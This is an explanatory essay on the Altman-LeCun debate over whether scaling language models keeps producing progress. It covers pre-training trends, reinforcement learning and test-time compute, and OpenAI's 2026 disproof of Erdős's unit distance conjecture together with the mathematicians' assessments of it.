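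AMI Labs does not appear to have released a product by early December 2026. In September, Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company's website lists factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare as intended uses and promises open publications and open-source software. The clearest result so far is H-JEPA, whose authors include Rabbat and LeCun and which came out in October with its code. One year is too short to expect much from a company that describes its work as long-term research.

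LeCun now has a large financial interest in being right about language models. A new venture fund also named him as a partner in July 2026, but its organizers scrapped it within eight hours over undisclosed "exclusive relationships" (Dina, 2026, *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours*).

Altman has an interest on the other side because he runs OpenAI, although he told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in it. He has also invested a lot of his own money in Helion, a fusion company that would benefit if data centers needed much more electricity.

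LeCun was already saying that scaled-up language models would not reach human-level intelligence while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily to build them. Financial interest therefore does not explain how he came to his view.

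## 2024 to 2026: scaling comes to mean more than larger models

In 2020, scaling a language model meant a larger pre-training run, with more parameters, text and chips. By May 2026, when Altman called bets against scaling misguided, laboratories also used a great deal of computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and to let finished models work longer on each answer. Some skeptics had bet only that larger pre-training runs would stop producing worthwhile gains, and for more than a year they seemed to be right.

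### The slowdown in pre-training

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Altman posted "there is no wall".

Sutskever gave his reasons at the NeurIPS conference that December. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that computing power keeps growing, while "we have but one internet". Under the Chinchilla recipe, a laboratory with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. Sutskever thought the field had already reached "peak data".

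A laboratory can also train on the same text repeatedly. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss on a fixed dataset keeps falling with more compute if developers adjust the training settings and combine several models. For five trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, its formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule does. This is a very long extrapolation, to some 300,000 times the compute used for GPT-3. It suggests that if text ran short, progress would need more compute but would not necessarily end.

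OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls its reception widely disappointing, and quotes an analyst who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a rival from Anthropic. OpenAI's launch figures were more favorable. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.5 scored 71%, against 54% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. But o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model, scored 80%. On a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-4o scored 31%, GPT-4.5 38% and o3-mini 61%. More pre-training still helped, but OpenAI could get better results for less money from reasoning models.

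GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Epoch AI attributes the reversal to time pressure. Anthropic was ahead in coding, customers had expected GPT-5 since 2023, and doing more post-training (everything after pre-training) was quicker on a smaller model. If that is right, schedules and costs drove the 2025 cutback in pre-training, and it is weak evidence about where pre-training stops working.

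### Reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check

The method that drew the money away from pre-training works best where a program can tell whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and coding. A common version goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and makes several attempts at it, say 16, writing out its working each time.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
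3. The training software subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It then moves on to new problems.

If checking a step or giving up on a bad idea leads to more right answers, the model will do it more often, without anyone having to show it how to solve the problem.

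With this method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, because every score then equals the average. It has to succeed sometimes before it can improve, and pre-training makes it capable enough to do so. Long tasks also delay learning. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that in the simple version a model learns nothing until it has finished the task and received a grade, which may come after hundreds of thousands of steps.

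Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what more of this training buys. Their experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They set aside 1,000 problems and tracked the share the model got right, R, as training compute C grew. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

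R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the share rises. For the team's final recipe, B was about 2 in one set of runs. At that value, the model has made 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid.

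The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. Reinforcement learning can therefore scale predictably, as pre-training does. But the fitted curve for the best recipe levelled off at only 61% of problems solved, and more compute alone would not raise that ceiling.

Other changes did raise the ceiling. With an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers raised it too, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Engineers had to find a good recipe before more compute would reliably improve the model, and they needed a lot of compute to tell which recipes were good.

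The ceiling is partly an assumption, because the formula always includes one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted the training of a 14-billion-parameter model with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The straight line has no ceiling below 100%. Both fitted well, and distinguishing them would require much longer runs.

It is also unclear how far such regularities extend beyond mathematics and code. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied small networks learning two video games. They could predict performance at up to 100 times the compute, but only after replacing the average game score with a rating based on how often one trained player beat another. In one game, the best model size also shrank for a while as compute grew. The team argues that not every environment will have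 a scaling law, which matters for work like management or legal advice, where no program can check the answer.

### Longer work on each answer

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering can do far more computation than one that must answer at once. It can also keep intermediate results in those tokens, as people do on paper when they multiply large numbers.

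OpenAI made this test-time compute a selling point of o1, which it released in preview in September 2024. The company published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both on each problem and in o1's reinforcement learning. Each further step of improvement therefore took several times as much compute as the last.

A model can also make many attempts. If it solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. This helps only if somebody, or some program, can recognize the right one. OpenAI tested several ways of choosing on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad:

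| System and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer of 64 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 as rated by a trained scorer | 93% |

By far the largest gain came from training a model to reason at length. Making 64 attempts instead of one added nine points. Test-time compute is much more valuable for a problem worth thousands of dollars to solve, such as an open conjecture, than for a routine question.

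### Pre-training in late 2026

While attention was on reasoning models, pre-training sped up again. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed collection of code from its own software. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the loss log-perplexity. The losses in the first column below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The second column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the right token.

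| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

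By these numbers, the people who reported a slowdown were partly right. At 0.022 a year, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, so the models OpenAI released over most of the three years after GPT-4 can't have improved much on it by this measure, partly because some were built to be cheap. But anyone who concluded in 2025 that pre-training had stopped producing significant gains was proved wrong within about a year.

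The data don't show that model size alone produced a breakthrough. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures but would like to see them plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not do. Raschka also mentions that laboratories tune the share of code in the training text. Since OpenAI measured the loss on code, training on a larger share of code could lower that loss without a comparable improvement in the model's general ability.

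Better data may account for much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that improvements in data were equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and improvements in models and training methods to using 3.7 times as much. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute and their tests were easy, so the split could be quite different at a leading laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency gains, rather than more compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

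The post suggests that tiny improvements in loss could bring large gains in ability as the loss nears its unknown lower limit, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (roughly, "OpenAI publishes internal perplexity data and calls for industry safety limits based on it").

### Did scale do it, or new methods?

Marcus thinks the turn to new methods proved him right. After the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, he wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the field was at last starting to realize that scaling would never get all the way to general intelligence, as he had said. If "scaling" means what it meant in 2020, he has a point. The systems that impressed people in 2025 and 2026 were not just larger versions of GPT-3. The clearest evidence is a comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3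 had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Pachocki draws the opposite lesson, that the later methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning also fits Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson", since it uses computation to find methods that nobody programmed. It starts from the kind of network that Marcus said would not be enough, and it draws little on the explicit symbols, world models and causal reasoning he recommends instead.

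The best controlled evidence on this comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models with 5 million to a billion parameters on records of human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. The pre-training loss predicted how well a model would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models trained on more games also improved faster. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern, so the evidence up to this point supports Pachocki.

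But as compute budgets grew, the share best spent on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. On easy puzzles, this training mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it went beyond "harnessing" existing ability and sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never tried, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. Even so, reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try much more than the chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries, which suggests that much of the ability was already there.

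It may not be possible to divide the credit between design and scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In an example with invented numbers, a design that saves about 10% in a small run is worth four times as much compute in a very large one. The larger gain depends on both the design and the scale.

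### Sutskever and the survey of AI researchers

Altman's view that skeptics can't let go of an old prediction is hardest to apply to Sutskever, who was one of the first believers in scale and then publicly changed his mind. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an "age of research" with much bigger computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

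His main reason was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to have the better career. He suggested that companies tend to choose reinforcement-learning problems that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which produces models like the first student. On this view, results on checkable problems overstate a model's ability at everything else.

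Two days after The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) covered the interview, the outlet added a clarification from him. He said scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. This is a claim about where scaling leads, not really a bet against it, and it is close to LeCun's, although the two men have different remedies in mind. Sutskever also has an interest in the question, because his company has raised $3 billion but has less computing power than the largest laboratories, and it would benefit if ideas mattered more than chips.

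Many researchers shared his doubt. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. The 475 respondents were mostly academics. The survey came six months after o1, so "current approaches" could reasonably have included reinforcement learning and test-time compute, but respondents may have read the phrase in different ways. The question also did not cover whether scaling would keep producing better models, so respondents could doubt that it would yield general intelligence and still expect most of what has happened since.

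That August, after GPT-5's lukewarm reception, Marcus cited the survey in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* and wrote of the doubters, "They were right." But the respondents had forecast what scaling would eventually yield, and he could not have known after only five months whether they were right.

### Altman's search for a new architecture

At Stanford's TreeHacks in February 2026, Altman said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. He advised using AI to help look for one. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that scaling would not reach general intelligence. In the May talk where he called bets against scaling misguided, Altman also said he expected a major rewrite of the training pipeline.

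Marcus reads too much into the February remark. Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, which is different from saying that general intelligence requires one. On the same evening he predicted that AGI would arrive before that year's sophomores graduated, and The Stanford Daily reports that he said OpenAI's early progress felt like "discovering a new law of physics". The comparison with the transformer also weakens Marcus's reading, because the transformer's main advantage over the LSTM was that it made scaling more effective, and a successor might well do the same.

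Marcus has a stronger case when he calls the remark a retrenchment. In January 2025 Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He could have believed that and still hoped for a better method, but a year later he was placing much more emphasis on a method that nobody had found.

Expecting a new architecture is consistent with expecting language models to keep scaling. But if larger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning, longer answers, a rewritten pipeline and a replacement for the transformer can all count as "LLMs scaling", almost any progress by OpenAI will prove Altman right. LeCun's definition of a pure language model has the opposite fault of being too narrow. To make a real bet, the two would have to agree in advance on what counts as a language model. One reasonable definition is a network that learns mainly by predicting text, whatever its internal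 design and later training. Altman would then lose if such systems stopped improving despite much more compute, or if something built on a different principle, such as JEPA, outperformed them on a task both men had named beforehand.

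## May 2026: the geometry result Altman offered as evidence

Altman's main evidence at Stanford was a theorem that OpenAI had announced the day before. It concerns a question from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart give 8 such pairs if they are in a row and 12 if they are in a three-by-three grid, six across and six down.

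Erdős saw that a finer grid can have more pairs of points one unit apart, because some diagonals also have length 1. A 16-by-16 grid with a spacing of 1 has 480 such pairs. If the spacing shrinks to one fifth, two points are a unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². A point in the middle now has 12 partners, up from 4. The whole grid has 976 pairs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

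By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős could get at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that the exponent also approaches 1 for the best possible arrangement. Nobody could prove it. Erdős had shown that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(3/2), and in 1984 three mathematicians lowered that limit to n^(4/3), where it remains. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof of his conjecture.

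OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The model gave no value for δ. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that it can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only when n grows about 3 × 10²¹ times larger, so nobody could draw an arrangement that shows the advantage. Within a week people had posted arguments online for a δ of about 0.036, some of them worked out partly with ChatGPT, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a table of the known bounds. The resulting exponent of about 1.036 is still far below the upper limit of 4/3.

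### How the construction works

The construction extends Erdős's grid. Each grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes factor in this number system, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both are at distance √65 from zero, because 4² + 7² = 8² + 1² = 65. Dividing the whole grid by √65 turns both into steps of length 1.

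With t such primes there are 2^t choices, so more primes give more unit steps. But each additional prime is larger than the last, and the product soon outgrows the grid. That is why Erdős's gain was so small. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system:

1. It replaced the numbers a + bi with a system in which each number has f complex coordinates. The "grid" then has 2f dimensions, and f can be as large as one likes.
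2. In a suitable system, each of the t primes breaks into f pairs of factors. There are then 2^(tf) ways to take one factor from each pair.
3. These factors are not always numbers in their own right, and the choices fall into h classes. At least 2^(tf)/h of them must share a class. Comparing the choices within that class yields as many genuine numbers, and each has length exactly 1 in every coordinate.
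4. The gain survives only if h does not grow too fast. The model used an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger number systems in which h stays below H^f for some fixed H. With enough primes, 2^t is greater than H, and the number of unit steps is at least e^(γf), where γ = t ln 2 − ln H.
5. It then kept only the points inside a bounded region. Their number n is at most e^(Bf), where B is another constant. Some steps lead out of the region, but each point still has on average at least e^(γf/2) partners.
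6. Finally, it kept only the first coordinate of each point, which flattens the grid onto a plane like a shadow. Every step has length 1 in that coordinate, so the pairs survive, and no two points land on the same spot.

Steps 5 and 6 together give at least ½ × n^(1 + γ/(2B)) pairs. The exponent exceeds 1 by γ/(2B), which stays the same however large f becomes.

Most of the parts were old. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that such towers exist, and later worked out how to make chosen primes break up completely at every level. The new step was using an endless sequence of number systems to place points on a plane.

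### How OpenAI got the proof and who checked it

OpenAI's published proof, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, reproduces the prompt and the model's answer. Another AI wrote the prompt, which defined the problem, asked for a complete proof or disproof without favouring either, and specified that partial progress would not count. The answer gives the whole argument in about three pages. An automated grading system rated it as very likely correct before anyone at OpenAI studied it closely. Lijie Chen ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result.

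The company says it had not trained this general-purpose reasoning model specifically for mathematics or given it outside software to search through proof strategies. The model solved this problem while staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

OpenAI also asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knows the theory of these towers, wrote that it soon convinced him. He and eight others then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a shorter proof and a comment by each of them. Their proof needs only one prime, while the model's used many. In June, *Beyond the Library* (2026) described a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two older theorems without proof.

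The theorem is secure, but outsiders know much less about how the model reached it. OpenAI did not release the model's original working, and instead published what Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* calls a "rewritten summary". Arul Shankar, one of the nine, noticed that most of the ideas in that summary were attempts at a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

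### The false alarm of October 2025

OpenAI had good reason to bring in outsiders first. Seven months earlier Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, had posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website cataloguing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom's site listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

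Weil deleted the post. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he had been amplifying a more careful post by Sellke, who wrote only that the problems were "listed as open". Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing and LeCun mocked it, in comments collected in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it would not have been evidence for Altman's claim about new knowledge.

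In May 2026 nobody could point to an earlier solution, the full proof was public, and Bloom was one of the nine people who vouched for it. A language model had already solved a minor open Erdős problem in January, when two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The new result stood out because the problem was famous and many good mathematicians had tried to solve it.

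### What the mathematicians thought of it

Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Litt called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. It was "a big relief" to learn that the model had disproved it, because a proof would have needed a major new idea, while a program might find a counterexample by luck after trying many things.

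Gowers then tried to make that intuition more precise by proposing to measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could rebuild it. Here the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to try number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 solution of a related Erdős problem, though he admits that he is speculating. He does not expect progress in AI mathematics to level off soon.

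The third hint was more useful than it may sound. Sawin explains in the same paper that the natural way to generalize the grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one picks, so a mathematician who tried it would see no sign that still larger systems might help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using number systems of increasing size, but he found that approach "very scary" because it takes a lot of time and often fails. He thinks AI systems may have an edge because they can keep working on such approaches "without getting overwhelmed".

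Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes the nine experts would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had gathered them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, though she says nobody had a reason to do that. An experiment with a weaker model lends her claim some support. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could disprove the conjecture after a small hint. This suggests that knowing where to look was a large part of the difficulty.

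Bloom had a related explanation for the 80-year wait. Solving the problem required someone to spend serious time on it, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth the effort, and know the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions. Asked whether the result teaches us something new about geometry, Bloom gave "a moderated yes", because it reveals that deep number theory matters to such questions. But he said it supplies no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, conceded in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

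Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues soon built on the idea, using related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about how quickly the number of distinct sums and products must grow as a set of numbers gets larger. Bloom had thought about that problem a good deal without suspecting that the answer was no.

OpenAI asked for these opinions, but the mathematicians wrote them without its direct involvement, and several included criticism. Wood complained that the model's paper did not credit closely related earlier work. In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI.

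### Marcus asks for the denominator

Gary Marcus replied on 21 May, almost certainly the day Altman spoke. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he called the result "clearly impressive" but noted that OpenAI had not said how many attempts had failed ("we have a numerator but not a denominator"). The company had also not disclosed how it trained the model, what the model cost to run, or whether it was any good at other things.

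This complaint is fair, but OpenAI partly answered it by measuring how often the model solves this problem with different amounts of test-time compute. With the largest allowance, it succeeded about half the time, according to Understanding AI, so the proof was not a rare fluke. OpenAI did not say how many Erdős problems were in its collection, so the number of others the model tried and failed to solve is still unknown.

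Other groups have published such figures, and they are low. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem tried. At $300 per problem tried, each solution cost roughly $12,000. Epoch AI later ran a controlled test of five systems with a budget of $300 per problem. The best system solved 3% and the other four solved none. At these rates, a system can be very useful to someone with a long list of problems, but it will usually fail to solve any particular one.

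Marcus's post also quotes a long email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, which gets one important fact wrong. Newport wrote that mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript and extracted the key parts to make a proof. The published answer shows that the model wrote a complete proof, and people later tidied and shortened it. Newport's warning about generalizing from the result is stronger. He argued that mathematics and programming suit language models unusually well, and that if this model were brilliant in some broader way, OpenAI would have shown it doing work that companies pay for.

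### How far the theorem supports Altman

The theorem confirms Altman's claim that language models can produce new knowledge. Nobody knew before May 2026 that the conjecture was false, and the model found both that it was false and why. Much published mathematics only combines existing ideas, so the result would still count as new knowledge if the model did the same.

It is much harder to say how far scaling deserves the credit. OpenAI has not published the model's size, its training compute or how it was trained, so nobody outside can compare it with a smaller model trained in the same way. The indirect evidence points in several directions:

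- Reinforcement learning very probably mattered. The OpenAI team whose model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad credited general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.
- Better pre-training may have helped too. In the losses that OpenAI published in November, the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics predicts text much better than GPT-4.
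- A particular model's size was not decisive. GPT-5.5 managed with a hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that arrived at the same central idea in 15 rounds of work, without internet access. The people who set up that run already knew that the conjecture was false, though, and this may have influenced how they went about it.

The theorem is good evidence for Altman if "LLMs scaling" includes reinforcement learning and longer answers. It provides very little evidence about whether larger pre-training runs alone would have produced the same result.

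The result has little bearing on LeCun's claims about the physical world, and his distinction between work a computer can check and other work already allowed for success in mathematics. But it does count somewhat against his other arguments. The model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which proof-checking software could not read until people and other AI systems had translated it, yet the output was good enough for an AI grader to judge. The working reportedly ran to hundreds of pages and ended in a correct proof, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that errors accumulate with every token.

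Altman also suggested that scientists had until recently ruled out a result like this, but no scientist who had done so can be identified. LeCun and others have made sweeping statements that language models cannot invent anything, but those are not forecasts about open problems in mathematics. The best-documented expectation from just before the result is Bloom's. On 16 April 2026 he included the unit distance problem in a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. He believed that AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of the ten, but he did not expect it within five weeks.

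## How LeCun and others reacted

Most people who heard about Altman's Stanford remarks probably read a news report and never watched the talk. The Decoder's report, the main one in English, is only a few paragraphs long. It included his concessions about long tasks and robotics but left out his comment that the warning about identity applies "in both directions". Without that comment, the warning seems aimed only at his opponents. The report also gave no date for the talk, so readers could not tell that the result he cited was only a day old.

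The quarrel got little attention in other coverage. The summary at the top of 李's article for Wallstreetcn is about start-ups, cheap tokens and the chip shortage, and does not mention LeCun. The article does include Altman's account of where his faith in scale came from, which The Decoder left out. He said he really learned the lesson at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Many smart people told him it had grown too big and should go back to funding about ten companies at a time. He thinks they were wrong, because much of its success came from the connections among founders in a large group.

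This explains Altman's confidence better than it justifies it. Anyone looking back at companies that grew very large will mostly find that growth worked, because many that grew too fast are gone. And no one can use a pattern among start-ups to predict where language models will stop improving. Altman admitted that his lack of a theory made him a little nervous.

### Amodei's similar remarks

The Decoder added that Dario Amodei had "recently made similar remarks" but did not say which. The most likely candidate is a Financial Times interview, quoted in its article *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow," Amodei said, and "We don't see anything slowing down." This matches Altman's forecast, but in the quoted remarks Amodei does not accuse other scientists of having held the field back, so they do not support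 Altman's claim about history.

The other candidate is an essay on AI policy that Amodei published shortly before the Stanford video came out. 林 (2026) reports in *AI指數級成長？* (roughly, "exponential growth in AI?") that Amodei argues scaling laws predict exponential growth in general cognitive ability as computing power increases. If those laws hold for another year or two, he says, what he calls "powerful AI" will probably arrive. That puts the date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which makes his forecast easier to check than Altman's.

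The claim about scaling laws is wrong as reported. The 2020 formulas, which Amodei helped write, predict only a model's loss, which falls slowly as compute grows. The exponential growth has been in the computing power companies buy. Abilities may well have grown quickly too, but that does not follow from the formulas.

The news site Mashable objected to the essay on different grounds, according to 林. It quoted Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Mythos attributed the identifiable gains to human research, not to help from AI. The card for Fable 5 reported no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. But these passages are about whether AI is speeding up its own development, and scaling could work as Amodei says even if people did all the research. Mashable also cited Marcus's doubts from 2022, which drew on GPT-3's trouble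 with reasoning and common sense. Models have since improved enormously at both.

### What LeCun said from June to October

News outlets do not seem to have reported a direct reply from LeCun to the Stanford remarks. But he had already made the opposite charge in a January interview with The New York Times. According to NYU's summary, he warned that the industry's heavy emphasis on language models risks stalling the development of genuinely intelligent systems. This claim needs the same kind of evidence as Altman's. LeCun would have to show that another approach could have gone further with the same people and chips.

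His first widely reported comments after the video were about money. On 18 June, The Next Web's *The 'godfather of AI' called xAI a failure* covered his CNBC interview. He said the cost of running AI models was not falling nearly fast enough, so the laboratories were losing money and investors were paying for most people's use. "That can't go on for very long," he said, adding that the companies would have to raise prices or cut costs, or there would be "a big bubble explosion".

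Altman's forecast could fail for this reason even if scaling still works technically. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that each further step of improvement took several times as much compute as the last, and customers may not be willing to pay several times as much for it. If investors then lost patience, progress from scaling could slow sharply. Altman himself has called AI costs a "huge issue", so the two men roughly agree on the problem.

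LeCun also called Elon Musk's company xAI "kind of a failure". He said its founding team had left or been fired, and that Musk now found it very hard to hire good people. If he is right, xAI's enormous supply of chips has not been enough for it to keep up. But Anthropic and Google both rent capacity in xAI's data centers, and Google alone pays around $920 million a month. This gives Altman some support, because companies probably wouldn't pay that much if they thought more computation had stopped being useful.

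In the same coverage, LeCun said that without world models "we're not going to have generalized reliable agentic systems", meaning AI that can reliably do many kinds of tasks on its own. This claim is more useful than "dead end" because people can check it against what agents do. It is also close to the weakness Altman conceded at Stanford, though he did not say that world models would fix it outside robotics.

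On 4 July LeCun wrote on X that current generative models cannot handle continuous signals from the real world. He named human language, computer languages and mathematics as exceptions. Five days later, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he returned to the broader claim, saying, according to Dina, that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols but will not lead to real intelligence.

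| Date | What LeCun said language models or other generative models could not do | How easy it is to test |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Learn from text that an object on a pushed table moves too | Easy, and it failed |
| February 2025 | Reach human-level AI through scaling alone | Hard until someone defines "human-level" and "scaling alone" |
| June 2026 | Become general, reliable agents without world models | Fairly easy, given a standard of reliability |
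| 4 July 2026 | Handle continuous real-world signals | Depends on what "handle" means |
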